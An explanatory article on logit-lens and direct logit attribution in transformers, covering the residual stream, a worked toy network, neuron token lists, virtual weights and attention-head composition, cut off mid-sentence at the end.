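# Logit-lens attribution between the components of a transformer, and where it misleads

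## How components write to and read from a transformer's shared state

Logit-lens attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much one part of a transformer contributes to the model's prediction of the next word. Transformers are the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The parts of a transformer add their outputs into a shared vector, and a matrix at the end turns that vector into a score for every possible next word. A researcher can therefore multiply one part's output by the same matrix to get scores for that part alone. The name comes from the logit lens, a related technique that applies the final step to the whole shared vector partway through the model.

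The calculation needs only one run of the model and some multiplication. Interpreting the resulting number is harder, and depends on how the components pass vectors to one another.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for two open-weight models. The model first replaces each input token with a learned vector, called its embedding. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, the embedding is a list of 768 numbers. The model then adds a second vector of the same length that encodes the token's position in the sequence, as *Can We Locate and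 Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two stages, an attention stage and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each stage computes a new vector at every token position and adds it to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers exchange information through it. If $h_0$ is the embedding at some position, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $\ell$ at that position, then after $L$ layers the stream holds

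$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(a_\ell + m_\ell\right).$$

Each attention stage runs several heads in parallel, and its output is the sum of their outputs. Textbooks describe joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its final residual stream is the sum of 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and the embedding, leaving aside some constant offsets. The larger gpt-oss model, whose stream is 2,880 numbers wide, has 36 layers of 64 heads, so its sum includes 2,304 head outputs and 36 MLP outputs.

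### What heads and MLP layers compute

An attention head moves information between token positions. It compares the residual stream at the current position with the stream at each position up to and including that one, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It projects the stream at each of those positions down to a small vector (commonly 64 numbers), averages these vectors using the weights, maps the average back up to full width, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that this involves two separate operations, with one set of matrices determining which positions the head reads from and another determining what it copies from them. With the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the streams it reads, but the weights themselves depend nonlinearly on the streams.

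An MLP layer works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

$$m = \sum_u g(x \cdot w_{\text{in},u})\, w_{\text{out},u}.$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream as the layer receives it. Neuron $u$ takes the dot product of $x$ with a fixed vector $w_{\text{in},u}$, applies a nonlinear function $g$, multiplies another fixed vector, $w_{\text{out},u}$, by the result, and adds the product to the stream. The simplest common choice of $g$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Newer designs have more complex MLP layers but still add their output to the stream. In the larger gpt-oss model, for example, each MLP layer holds 128 separate sub-networks, and a small routing step selects four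 for each token.

A neuron's $w_{\text{in}}$ is a read direction, whose dot product with the residual stream drives the neuron. Its $w_{\text{out}}$ is a write direction, along which the neuron adds its output. Both terms apply well beyond neurons. A component is any unit that adds a vector to the stream, such as an attention head, a whole MLP layer or a single neuron.

### Reading as a dot product

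The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so $(2,1,0)\cdot(0,1,0) = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1$. When the read direction has length one, its dot product with another vector is how far that vector extends along it, and is negative if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. A read direction of any other length multiplies this value by that length. Perpendicular vectors have a dot product of zero, so a neuron cannot respond to anything another component adds at right angles to its read direction.

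The dot product distributes over addition: $(u+v)\cdot r = u\cdot r + v\cdot r$. So when a neuron takes the dot product of its read direction with the residual stream, the result is the sum of that direction's dot products with each earlier component's output. Each earlier component therefore has a definite share of the neuron's input.

The individual entries of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The rotation changes the entries but preserves the dot product between any write direction and any read direction. To find out what a component's output is for, researchers therefore compare it with directions that later parts of the model read, instead of inspecting its entries one by one.

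### From the last vector to a score for every token

The model rescales the stream before each component reads it, and again after the last layer. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that this is done because the stream is a sum of more and more vectors, so its length grows with depth. The two usual methods are layer normalisation and RMSNorm. Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, which gpt-oss uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. In both methods, only the division depends nonlinearly on the input. Elhage and colleagues fold the other steps into the neighbouring weight matrices, leaving a single number that multiplies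 the whole vector.

The normalised vector then meets the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that turns it into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. A final function called softmax converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the three operations in one line, with LN for the normalisation:

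$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\right).$$

Each token has its own vector in the unembedding, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final state, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes. The vector is therefore a read direction like a neuron's, except that no nonlinear function follows the dot product.

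Since the final state is a sum and the dot product distributes over sums, the logit splits as well. Ferrando and colleagues write it, omitting the normalisation, as one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the embedding. The same split works in a real model if the normalisation scale is held at its value from the actual run, and the terms then add up to the logit exactly, once constant offsets are included. This makes it appealing to ask how much each component contributed. Most neural networks offer no such breakdown, because each layer replaces the previous layer's output and no part of the final vector can be traced to, say, layer three. But the terms in a transformer's sum are not independent, because later components compute their outputs from a stream that already contains the earlier ones, and the sum does not show this dependence.

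Some recent architectures depart from the plain sum. The DeepSeek-V4 models widen the residual stream into several parallel streams, and each layer mixes these with a learned matrix before adding its own output (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). One component's output may therefore reach a later component spread over several streams. Attention Residuals, described in *Depth Memory* (2026), give each layer its own weighted sum of the earlier outputs, whereas the standard design gives every output a weight of one. The weights depend on the outputs themselves, so changing one component's output also changes how strongly a later layer receives the others. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. Researchers developed the methods on single-stream transformers, and the arithmetic below applies to those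 models.

### Features, superposition and learned substitutes

Attention heads and neurons are units of the architecture, but they are often poor units for explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Many researchers therefore work with features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in a model's internal vectors whose activity both predicts a concept and causally affects it. In practice, the structure is usually a direction.

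A leading explanation for why some neurons respond to unrelated concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than its vectors have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so the features would have to be nearly perpendicular instead, and reading one would pick up a little of others. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have a hundred times as many. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can respond to unrelated concepts for other reasons.

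A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such features. Researchers train it to rebuild a model's internal vector as a combination of directions from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty that keeps only a few directions active at a time. A transcoder has nearly the same form, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. Each of its features has a read direction, a nonlinear function and a write direction, as a neuron does, and counts as a component in the same sense. However, a transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces, and the learned dictionary is not unique. Barez and colleagues report that retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random starting point often reproduces fewer than half of its features.

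### A network small enough to check by hand

An invented network illustrates the arithmetic. It has a stream of width 3, one token position, two components, two vocabulary tokens (T and S) and no normalisation. Its read directions all lie along the axes to keep the sums short, but by the rotation argument this choice doesn't affect the results.

The embedding is $(0,0,1)$. Component A comes first and writes $(2,1,0)$, which we take as given. Component B comes later and acts as a single neuron. It reads along $(0,1,0)$, subtracts a threshold of 0.5, applies a ReLU, and writes the result times $(3,0,0)$. The unembedding direction is $(1,0,0)$ for token T and $(0,0,1)$ for token S.

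After A writes, the stream is $(0,0,1) + (2,1,0) = (2,1,1)$. B's dot product with it is 1. Subtracting the threshold leaves 0.5, which the ReLU passes unchanged, so B writes $0.5 \times (3,0,0) = (1.5,0,0)$. The final state is $(3.5,1,1)$. Token T scores 3.5 and token S scores 1, and softmax over these two gives T a probability of about 92%.

| Source | Vector added | Part of T's score | Part of S's score |
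|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| A | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| B | (1.5, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Final state | (3.5, 1, 1) | 3.5 | 1 |

The dot product of A's output with T's read direction is 2, which is A's entry in the table. The dot product of the same output with B's read direction is 1. This is an example of the connection between components that Elhage and colleagues generalise as virtual weights. Both numbers are correct as arithmetic, and neither required a second run of the network.

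These numbers are less clear as measures of A's role. The table lists 1.5 points of T's score under B, although everything B read came from A, since the embedding has nothing along $(0,1,0)$. The projection of 1 onto B leaves out both the threshold and what B then writes. These connections are easy to trace by eye in a network of two components, but a real model has thousands, and researchers often have the projections long before they have traced anything else. They therefore need to know when they can infer what a component does from such a number.

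## Reading a component's output as changes in the next-token scores

Before researchers applied the unembedding to single components, nostalgebraist (2020) used it to read whole residual-stream states. *interpreting GPT* applied the final step of a 48-layer version of GPT-2, whose residual stream is 1,600 numbers wide, to the stream after every layer instead of only after the last.

### The logit lens on GPT-2

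If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, the method computes

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell).$$

nostalgebraist named this the logit lens. For the last layer it gives the model's real logits. For an earlier layer it gives the logits that would result if every later layer added nothing. In the invented network the lens gives token T a probability of 27% on the embedding alone, 73% after component A has written, and 92% after B.

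nostalgebraist ran the lens on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the early layers it gave either nonsense or loose guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. The guesses then improved, and often came close to the final prediction long before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". Later guesses were not always right: after "model with 175" the lens moved from "million" to a comma, where the text has "billion".

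The post first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input at once, because after a single layer the lens distribution was much closer to the final prediction than to the input token. Two readers suggested measuring the distance from the input instead. On that measure, the change after the first layer was far smaller, and many input tokens kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257. In another example, a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", and the lens ranked "plasma" low at the position that predicts it until the very last layers. The lens cannot show whether the model had not yet fetched the word to that position or held it there in a form that the unembedding does not pick up.

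nostalgebraist explained the lens's success partly by the residual connections, which make it easy for a layer to leave the stream's directions as they are. A model could perform the same computation while rotating the stream at every layer, and the lens would then fail. The method thus assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, an assumption that a newer readout, the Jacobian lens, aims to remove, according to *J-Lens*, a forum post that tests it on GPT-2.

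### From a whole state to one component

Direct logit attribution asks how much of a token's final logit came from one component. The derivation starts with the last normalisation. For layer normalisation,

$$\text{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \bar h}{\sigma(h)} + \beta,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the entries of $h$, $\sigma(h)$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and offset, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Let $u_t$ be the unembedding vector of token $t$. Multiply $u_t$ entry by entry by $\gamma$, then subtract the average of the resulting entries from each of them, and call the result $\tilde u_t$. The logit becomes

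$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{\tilde u_t \cdot h_L}{\sigma} + k_t,$$

with $k_t = u_t \cdot \beta$, a constant that does not depend on the input. The final state $h_L$ is a sum of component outputs $c$, so

$$\text{logit}_t = k_t + \sum_c \frac{\tilde u_t \cdot c}{\sigma}.$$

Each term in the sum is one component's direct logit attribution for token $t$. The equation is exact only for the run that supplied $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole state and would change if a component's output changed.

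In a network without normalisation, a component's attribution equals the change in the lens scores when its output is added. For example, A's attribution of 2 for T is the step from 0 to 2 in the lens scores. In GPT-2 the two quantities differ, because the lens divides each intermediate state by that state's own standard deviation, while attribution divides every component's output by the final state's standard deviation. An early component can therefore change the lens scores a lot and still have a small attribution.

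### The calculation in practice

For one prompt, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the model once. Store every component's output at the position where the model makes its prediction, and the final $\sigma$.
2. Fold the normalisation weights into the unembedding, which means computing $\tilde u_t$ in place of $u_t$.
3. Centre the logits by subtracting the average of $\tilde u_t$ over the whole vocabulary from each token's vector.
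4. Choose a second token $s$ as a comparison, and use the difference $\tilde u_t - \tilde u_s$ as the direction of interest.
5. Take the dot product of that direction with each stored output and divide by $\sigma$. The terms and the constants should add up to the difference between the two logits that the model produced.

Folding is easy to get wrong when a second tool repeats it. According to the documentation of Tuned Lens, a software library for reading intermediate states, users should switch folding off because the library's lens applies the final normalisation itself.

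Centring is needed because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. A component that added 5 points to both T and S would have an attribution of 5 for T but no effect on the prediction. In the invented network, centring changes A's scores from 2 for T and 0 for S to 1 and −1. Centring matters when a researcher ranks tokens or judges the sign of a score. It doesn't change the difference between two tokens' scores, because the average cancels.

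The difference also has a direct meaning in terms of probability:

$$\text{logit}_t - \text{logit}_s = \log\frac{p_t}{p_s}.$$

In the invented network, T's score is 2.5 points higher than S's. A contributes 2 points to this difference, B contributes 1.5, and the embedding contributes −1. T is therefore about 12 times as probable as S.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a widely used interpretability library, applies the method to GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The right continuation is "Mary", and the comparison token is "John". Over eight prompts, the right name's lead ranged from 1.72 to 5.77 points and averaged 3.55, which makes it roughly 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Comparing two names removes the contribution of components that only raise the score of names in general. The tutorial also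 gives each sentence twice with the roles swapped, because the model favours some names regardless of their role. The final normalisation's offset alone favours "John" over "Mary" by 1 point, which is counted in $k_t$ and not in any component's contribution.

The comparison token determines what the attribution can detect. A component that raises both names by 4 points gets an attribution of zero, although it may be the reason the model predicts a name at all. A positive difference may come from lowering "John" or from raising "Mary", so it helps to look at the two centred scores separately.

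### Splitting a head's term

Because a head averages over positions, its attribution splits by position. Let $x_j$ be the stream at position $j$ when it enters the head's layer, $\alpha_j$ the head's attention weight on that position, and $W_{OV}$ the matrix that combines the head's projection down to a small vector with its map back to full width. Leaving constants aside, the head's term is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\frac{\tilde u_t \cdot W_{OV}\,\text{LN}(x_j)}{\sigma}.$$

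*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* adds up these terms over heads and layers to get each input word's contribution to the score. In one example, GPT-2 Small is given "A report about the Impressionists" and scores "has" 3.1 points higher than "have" as the next word. The method attributes this difference to "report", the singular noun that governs the verb, even though the plural "Impressionists" is closer to it.

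Assigning credit to input words rather than positions requires a further assumption. By the middle layers, the stream at the position of "Impressionists" also contains information that heads have brought from "report". One version of the method does not account for this. Another, ALTI-Logit, estimates what share of each state came from each input word and divides the credit in proportion. Suppose the states at two positions contribute 10 and 4 points to a token, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second. "Upon" then receives $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$ points. The shares are estimates, calculated by treating each state as a weighted average of the states one layer earlier, whereas the split by position is exact when the attention weights are held fixed.

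The same work tested both versions on sentence pairs in which grammar determines the right word, and checked how highly each method ranked the word that determines it, such as the subject of a verb. Both agreed with the grammar better than methods that use gradients or delete input words. ALTI-Logit did best when the determining word was far away. This test measures agreement with a linguist's expectations, but a model can choose the right verb form using some other cue. Deleting a word does test the model's own dependence on it, although the model might handle the shortened sentence differently anyway.

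A researcher can also split a head's term by what earlier components wrote at the source position, since $x_j$ is itself a sum. This requires also holding fixed the attention weights and the normalisation at the head's input. A forum post, *logit prisms*, does this for a head in layer 15 that reads from the token "France" when the model names a capital. The largest share came from the embedding of "France", and the post infers that the embedding already contains the capital. However, the head's own matrix stands between the embedding and the unembedding, so the association between country and capital may be stored there instead. A researcher can split the term by features in the same way if a sparse autoencoder rebuilds $x_j$ as a sum of feature directions. Each feature then gets a term, as does the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

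### Word lists from MLP neurons

An MLP layer's output splits naturally by neuron. A neuron's write direction is fixed, so its attribution for each token is its activation times a fixed score for that token, divided by $\sigma$. These attributions rank the whole vocabulary in the same order for every input on which the activation is positive. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, examined whether people can make sense of these rankings.

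Graduate students in language processing examined ten randomly chosen neurons from each layer of GPT-2 Small and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, for a total of 280 neurons. They looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each neuron and noted any pattern that at least four of those tokens shared. One GPT-2 neuron, for example, had a list that included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". The students also judged random vectors with the same mean and spread as the neurons' vectors, and the outputs of whole MLP layers.

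| Vectors | Top tokens matching a concept, WikiLM | Top tokens matching a concept, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole MLP outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The figures for neurons and whole outputs exclude lists of stopwords and punctuation. Single neurons were clearly easier to interpret than random vectors, and the gap was wider for semantic concepts, which covered 24.9% of the neurons' top tokens in GPT-2 against 4% for random vectors. Whole outputs were no easier to interpret than random vectors. An MLP layer's attribution to a chosen token is still exact, but its list of top tokens may mean little even when its neurons have clear lists.

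Geva and colleagues then studied how such updates change the prediction in WikiLM and a larger GPT-2, using the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. In GPT-2, the highest score a token received from any one of these neurons averaged 8.5 for tokens that rose to the top and stayed there, and 4.0 for tokens that lost the top place. For the latter, the average score was close to zero. They concluded that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens, and that a token loses the top place because others overtake it.

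The comparison of 8.5 with 4.0 supports the idea that a few neurons push the winning token hard. The claim about the losing tokens depends on the zero point, which is where centring matters. Geva and colleagues treat any positive score as raising a token's probability. If an update adds a score $s_w$ to each token $w$, the probability of token $t$ actually changes by the factor

$$\frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t} = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_w p_w\,e^{s_w}}.$$

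The probability of $t$ rises only if $e^{s_t}$ exceeds the average in the denominator. An update that adds 1 to T's score and 3 to S's makes T less likely, even though T's score rises. A raw change near zero in a token's score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has little effect on that token's probability.

They also tested the lists by intervention, which is better evidence than reading them. They picked ten GPT-2 neurons by hand whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank", fixed the activations at a high value, and generated text from 1,225 prompts that tend to produce abusive continuations. The share of toxic outputs fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Ten neurons chosen by an automatic toxicity grader, from the same kind of list, reduced the share only to 52.7%. So the hand-picked neurons, when held at a high activation,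 shift the output roughly as their lists suggest. They did not test what those neurons do at their normal activations.

### Reading weights without any input

A neuron's fixed ranking of tokens can be computed from the weights, without running the model. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended this to every weight matrix, working mostly with GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so a list of tokens can describe an input as well as an output. They describe a neuron's read direction by the tokens whose vectors it matches best. For a head, they place $W_{OV}$ between two copies of the token matrix, which gives a value for every pair of tokens that measures how strongly attending to one would raise the score of the other.

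Several of the 384 heads had recognisable pairs, organised by gender, geography or parts of words, but Dar and colleagues chose these heads by hand. They also showed neurons whose read and write directions shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens, a condition that about 5% of neurons met. These examples show that some weights can plausibly be read as words, but not how common such weights are.

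Dar and colleagues leave out biases and normalisation because, they argue, normalisation changes only a vector's length. That is true of the division by $\sigma$, but the learned scale $\gamma$ also changes the direction unless it is folded into the weights first. Even so, they report that the readings worked well without this step.

One of their results fits poorly with the idea that readable tokens reveal an effect on the output. They trained the top three layers of a small GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive, and projected the changes in the weights. The changes often gave words like "amazing" and "masterpiece", but only in the matrices that read from the stream, not in those that write to it. The readable tokens therefore reflected a change in what the layers respond to, and did not indicate what the layers would then add to the scores.

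### Different calculations under one name

These readings measure different things, as component B in the invented network shows. People sometimes call them all "logit lens" because each ends with the same multiplication.

| Reading | Vector projected | Score for T | Score for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens after B | (3.5, 1, 1) | 3.5 | 1 |
| Direct logit attribution of B | (1.5, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
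| B's write direction alone | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |

The lens reading includes everything written to the residual stream so far, so a high score for T does not show that B contributed to it. Reading B's effect from its weights leaves out its activation, which was 0.5 in this run but could have been zero.

"Direct logit attribution" also has a second meaning that involves no projection. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) uses the term for replacing one component's output at a time and recording the change in the logit. In the invented network, replacing A's output with zero lowers T's score by 3.5, rather than the 2 given by the projection, because B then has nothing to respond to.

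The difference affects how to interpret their conclusion. They studied a transformer that turns numerical data into equations, and ranked its components by the change caused by replacing each one. They then replaced all the components at once and restored them in ranked order. Restoring the first 50 did not improve performance, and the model worked again only after almost all had been restored. They concluded that direct logit attribution does not reliably identify the components a model uses. However, they tested rankings from single replacements and did not test the projection method. Projection would not even apply directly to these components, because they belong to the model's encoder, a separate stack whose outputs reach the final scores only through the attention heads of another stack.

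### Why a readable list is not evidence of function

A researcher can use a neuron's list of top tokens to describe what it does, such as "this neuron promotes food words". Some lists will look meaningful by chance. In Geva and colleagues' study, this happened with random vectors for up to about a fifth of their tokens. A researcher who searches tens of thousands of neurons for striking examples will find some even if most neurons have no clear interpretation.

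A ranking also leaves out size, so multiplying a write direction by 0.001 gives the same list. A neuron can have a coherent list and hardly ever activate, or activate only where the prediction is already settled. Geva and colleagues found a group of neurons in the upper layers whose lists consist of rare and unlikely tokens. These neurons tended to be active when the next token was easy to guess, and Geva and colleagues suggest that they carry the existing prediction forward without changing its top candidates. A reader who had only the lists would infer instead that the neurons promote rare tokens.

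The fact that information can be extracted from a component is generally weak evidence that the model uses it there. Van Breda and Acar recently tested this with a different method, training small classifiers to recover the model's next symbol from a component's activity. The classifiers did slightly better on components that their search had identified as part of the mechanism for a symbol than on components outside it, but the difference was rarely statistically significant.

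The lists can also fail to show what a component does. In the invented network, B's read direction is $(0,1,0)$, which is perpendicular to the unembedding vectors of both tokens. Projected onto the vocabulary, it scores zero for T and S, so a researcher looking for readable components would overlook it. The projection also misses part of A's output, $(2,1,0)$. A's attribution of 2 for T comes entirely from the first entry, but B responds only to the 1 in the second. To detect that part, one has to project A's output onto B's read direction.

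## Projecting onto later heads, neurons and features

The unembedding is one of many matrices that read the residual stream. A researcher can estimate what a component contributes to a later neuron by doing the same calculation with the neuron's read direction in place of a token's. In the invented network, this calculation reveals the connection from A to B.

### Virtual weights

Take a neuron $u$ in one MLP layer and a neuron $v$ in a later one. On a given input, $u$ has activation $a_u$ and adds $a_u\,w_{\text{out},u}$ to the stream. It therefore contributes

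$$a_u\,(w_{\text{in},v}\cdot w_{\text{out},u})$$

to the dot product that drives $v$. The activation changes with the input, but the term in brackets depends only on the model's weights. Elhage and colleagues call such a number a virtual weight. It works like a direct connection between the two neurons, although the model does not store it anywhere.

The columns of $W_{\text{out}}^{1}$ are the write directions of the earlier layer's neurons, and the rows of $W_{\text{in}}^{2}$ are the read directions of the later layer's neurons. The product $W_{\text{in}}^{2}W_{\text{out}}^{1}$ contains the virtual weight between each earlier neuron and each later one. The layers need not be adjacent, because the residual connection carries the earlier layer's output to all later layers. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer, so there are about 9.4 million virtual weights between any two layers. All 66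 pairs of layers together have about 620 million, roughly five times the number of parameters in the model.

The fixed token scores of the previous section are a special case, in which the unembedding takes the place of the later layer.

Later components read a normalised stream, so the learned scale again has to be multiplied into the read direction, and each contribution has to be divided by the stream's standard deviation at that point. The divisor is the same for everything one neuron reads at one position, so it affects comparisons between neurons in different layers but not which source contributes most to a given neuron.

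### Three ways one head can feed another

A neuron has one read direction, but an attention head reads the stream in three ways. It computes a query from the stream at the current position and a key from the stream at each position it might attend to. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, which softmax turns into an attention weight. The head also computes a value at each position, which is the content it moves. If $x_i$ is the stream at the current position and $x_j$ the stream at a source position, the score is

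$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

leaving constants aside. An earlier head's output can enter through $x_i$, through $x_j$, or through the value. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Each has its own matrix product, with 1 marking the earlier head and 2 the later one.

| Route | Where the earlier head wrote | Matrix product | What it changes in the later head |
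|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Current position | $(W_{QK}^{2})^\top W_{OV}^{1}$ | Where it attends |
| Key | Source position | $W_{QK}^{2}\,W_{OV}^{1}$ | Where it attends |
| Value | Source position | $W_{OV}^{2}\,W_{OV}^{1}$ | What it moves |

Induction heads, which continue repeated text, depend on key composition. Suppose a text contains "green lamp" and later "green" again. An earlier head records at "lamp" that the previous token was "green". The induction head computes its key at "lamp" from this record, and its query at the second "green" matches that key. The head therefore attends to "lamp" and raises its score as the next token. The earlier head's own logit attribution would not show this role.

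GPT-2 Small uses the other two routes on sentences like those in the TransformerLens tutorial, where "John" appears twice and "Mary" is the right continuation. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) builds on earlier experiments that identified the heads involved. A duplicate-token head marks the second "John" as a repeat. Inhibition heads pick up this mark through their values and write a signal at the last position. A mover head, which copies names to the output, reads the signal through its query and attends less to "John", so it copies "Mary".

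Projecting a head's output onto the vocabulary may reveal little about what the head does, as the inhibition heads show. In one test, Merullo and colleagues checked whether the top token in the projection was the one the head had attended to. It always was for the mover head and never was for the inhibition heads. Interventions showed that the inhibition signal encodes the position of the name to avoid, first or second, regardless of what the names are.

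Value composition is the easiest of the three to analyse. With the attention weights fixed, two heads in sequence act like a single head with matrix $W_{OV}^{2}W_{OV}^{1}$, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 of these, one for each pair of heads in different layers, and more if longer chains are counted. Removing all the virtual heads at once from their two-layer model had little effect on its performance, though Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

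Query and key composition are harder because the score multiplies two streams. With the source stream fixed, the head's read direction on the query side is $W_{QK}\,x_j$, which changes whenever $x_j$ does. The effects of query-side and key-side contributions also aren't additive. Suppose the query and the key are single numbers, each the sum of 1 from the embedding and 1 from an earlier head. The score is $2\times 2 = 4$. Removing the earlier head's contribution from either the query or the key lowers the score by 2, but removing it from both lowers the score by 3 rather than 4.

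### Scoring a connection from the weights

To compare thousands of pairs of heads, researchers reduce each matrix product to a single number. The composition score of Elhage and colleagues is

$$\frac{\lVert W^{2}W^{1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W^{1}\rVert_F},$$

where $W^1$ is the earlier head's $W_{OV}$, $W^2$ is the later head's matrix for the route in question, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The denominator stops heads with large weights from scoring highly for that reason alone.

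Even random matrices score above zero. In $d$ dimensions, the squared dot product of two random unit vectors averages $1/d$, and so does the squared score of two randomly oriented matrices. In GPT-2 Small, where $d = 768$, random matrices therefore score about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. Elhage and colleagues subtract a baseline of this kind, measured on random matrices of the same shapes.

In their two-layer model, the score identified the key composition between a previous-token head and the induction heads. But their published diagram contained an error because their software had moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other, which changes the product's norm but not its eigenvalues. The corrected diagram still shows this connection, along with two of the induction heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

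The score works less well in larger models. Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 Small did not reliably score higher than random pairs. An idealised calculation, in which each head's matrix uses 64 directions with equal strength, suggests why. If the later head reads exactly the 64 directions that the earlier one writes, the score is $1/8 = 0.125$. If they share only one direction and the rest are random, the score is about 0.039, barely above the 0.036 for unrelated heads. Yet one shared direction may be enough to pass on a signal such as "avoid the first name".

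A high score can also mislead, though it is still a reason to investigate a pair of heads further. The score weights all directions equally, although the earlier head may rarely write along the matching ones on real text. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the earlier head raises or lowers the later head's attention score. It also doesn't depend on whether the two heads are ever active on the same text.

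### Splitting a head into single directions

The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, can separate a narrow connection from the rest of a head. It writes a matrix as

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top,$$

where the $u_k$ are mutually perpendicular vectors of length one, the $v_k$ are too, and each $\sigma_k$ is a positive strength. Each term reads along $v_k$ and writes along $u_k$, like a neuron without a nonlinear function. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such terms. In the idealised pair of heads above, the term with the matching direction scores 0.125 on its own and the other 63 score about 0.036 each.

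Merullo and colleagues found this pattern in the weights of real heads. One term of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) composed with the query of mover head 9.9 at five standard deviations above the average, far more strongly than any of its other terms. The duplicate-token head fed the inhibition heads through two such terms. However, no term stood out for key composition between a previous-token head and an induction head.

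They tested the terms by deleting them from the weights and measuring the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the highest-scoring term of a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although for one of the four heads the deletion had little effect. The difference averaged 0.7 in the intact model, about 0.3 when each head kept only its highest-scoring term, and 0.04 when each head kept only the term with the largest $\sigma_k$. The size of a term was therefore a poor guide to its importance for this task.

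These results depended on knowing in advance which heads to examine. The method is also hard to apply to models that use rotary position embeddings, which are common. These models rotate queries and keys according to their positions before comparing them, so each head has a different $W_{QK}$ for every distance between tokens.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, apply the decomposition to one attention score on one input. Leaving constants aside, the score becomes

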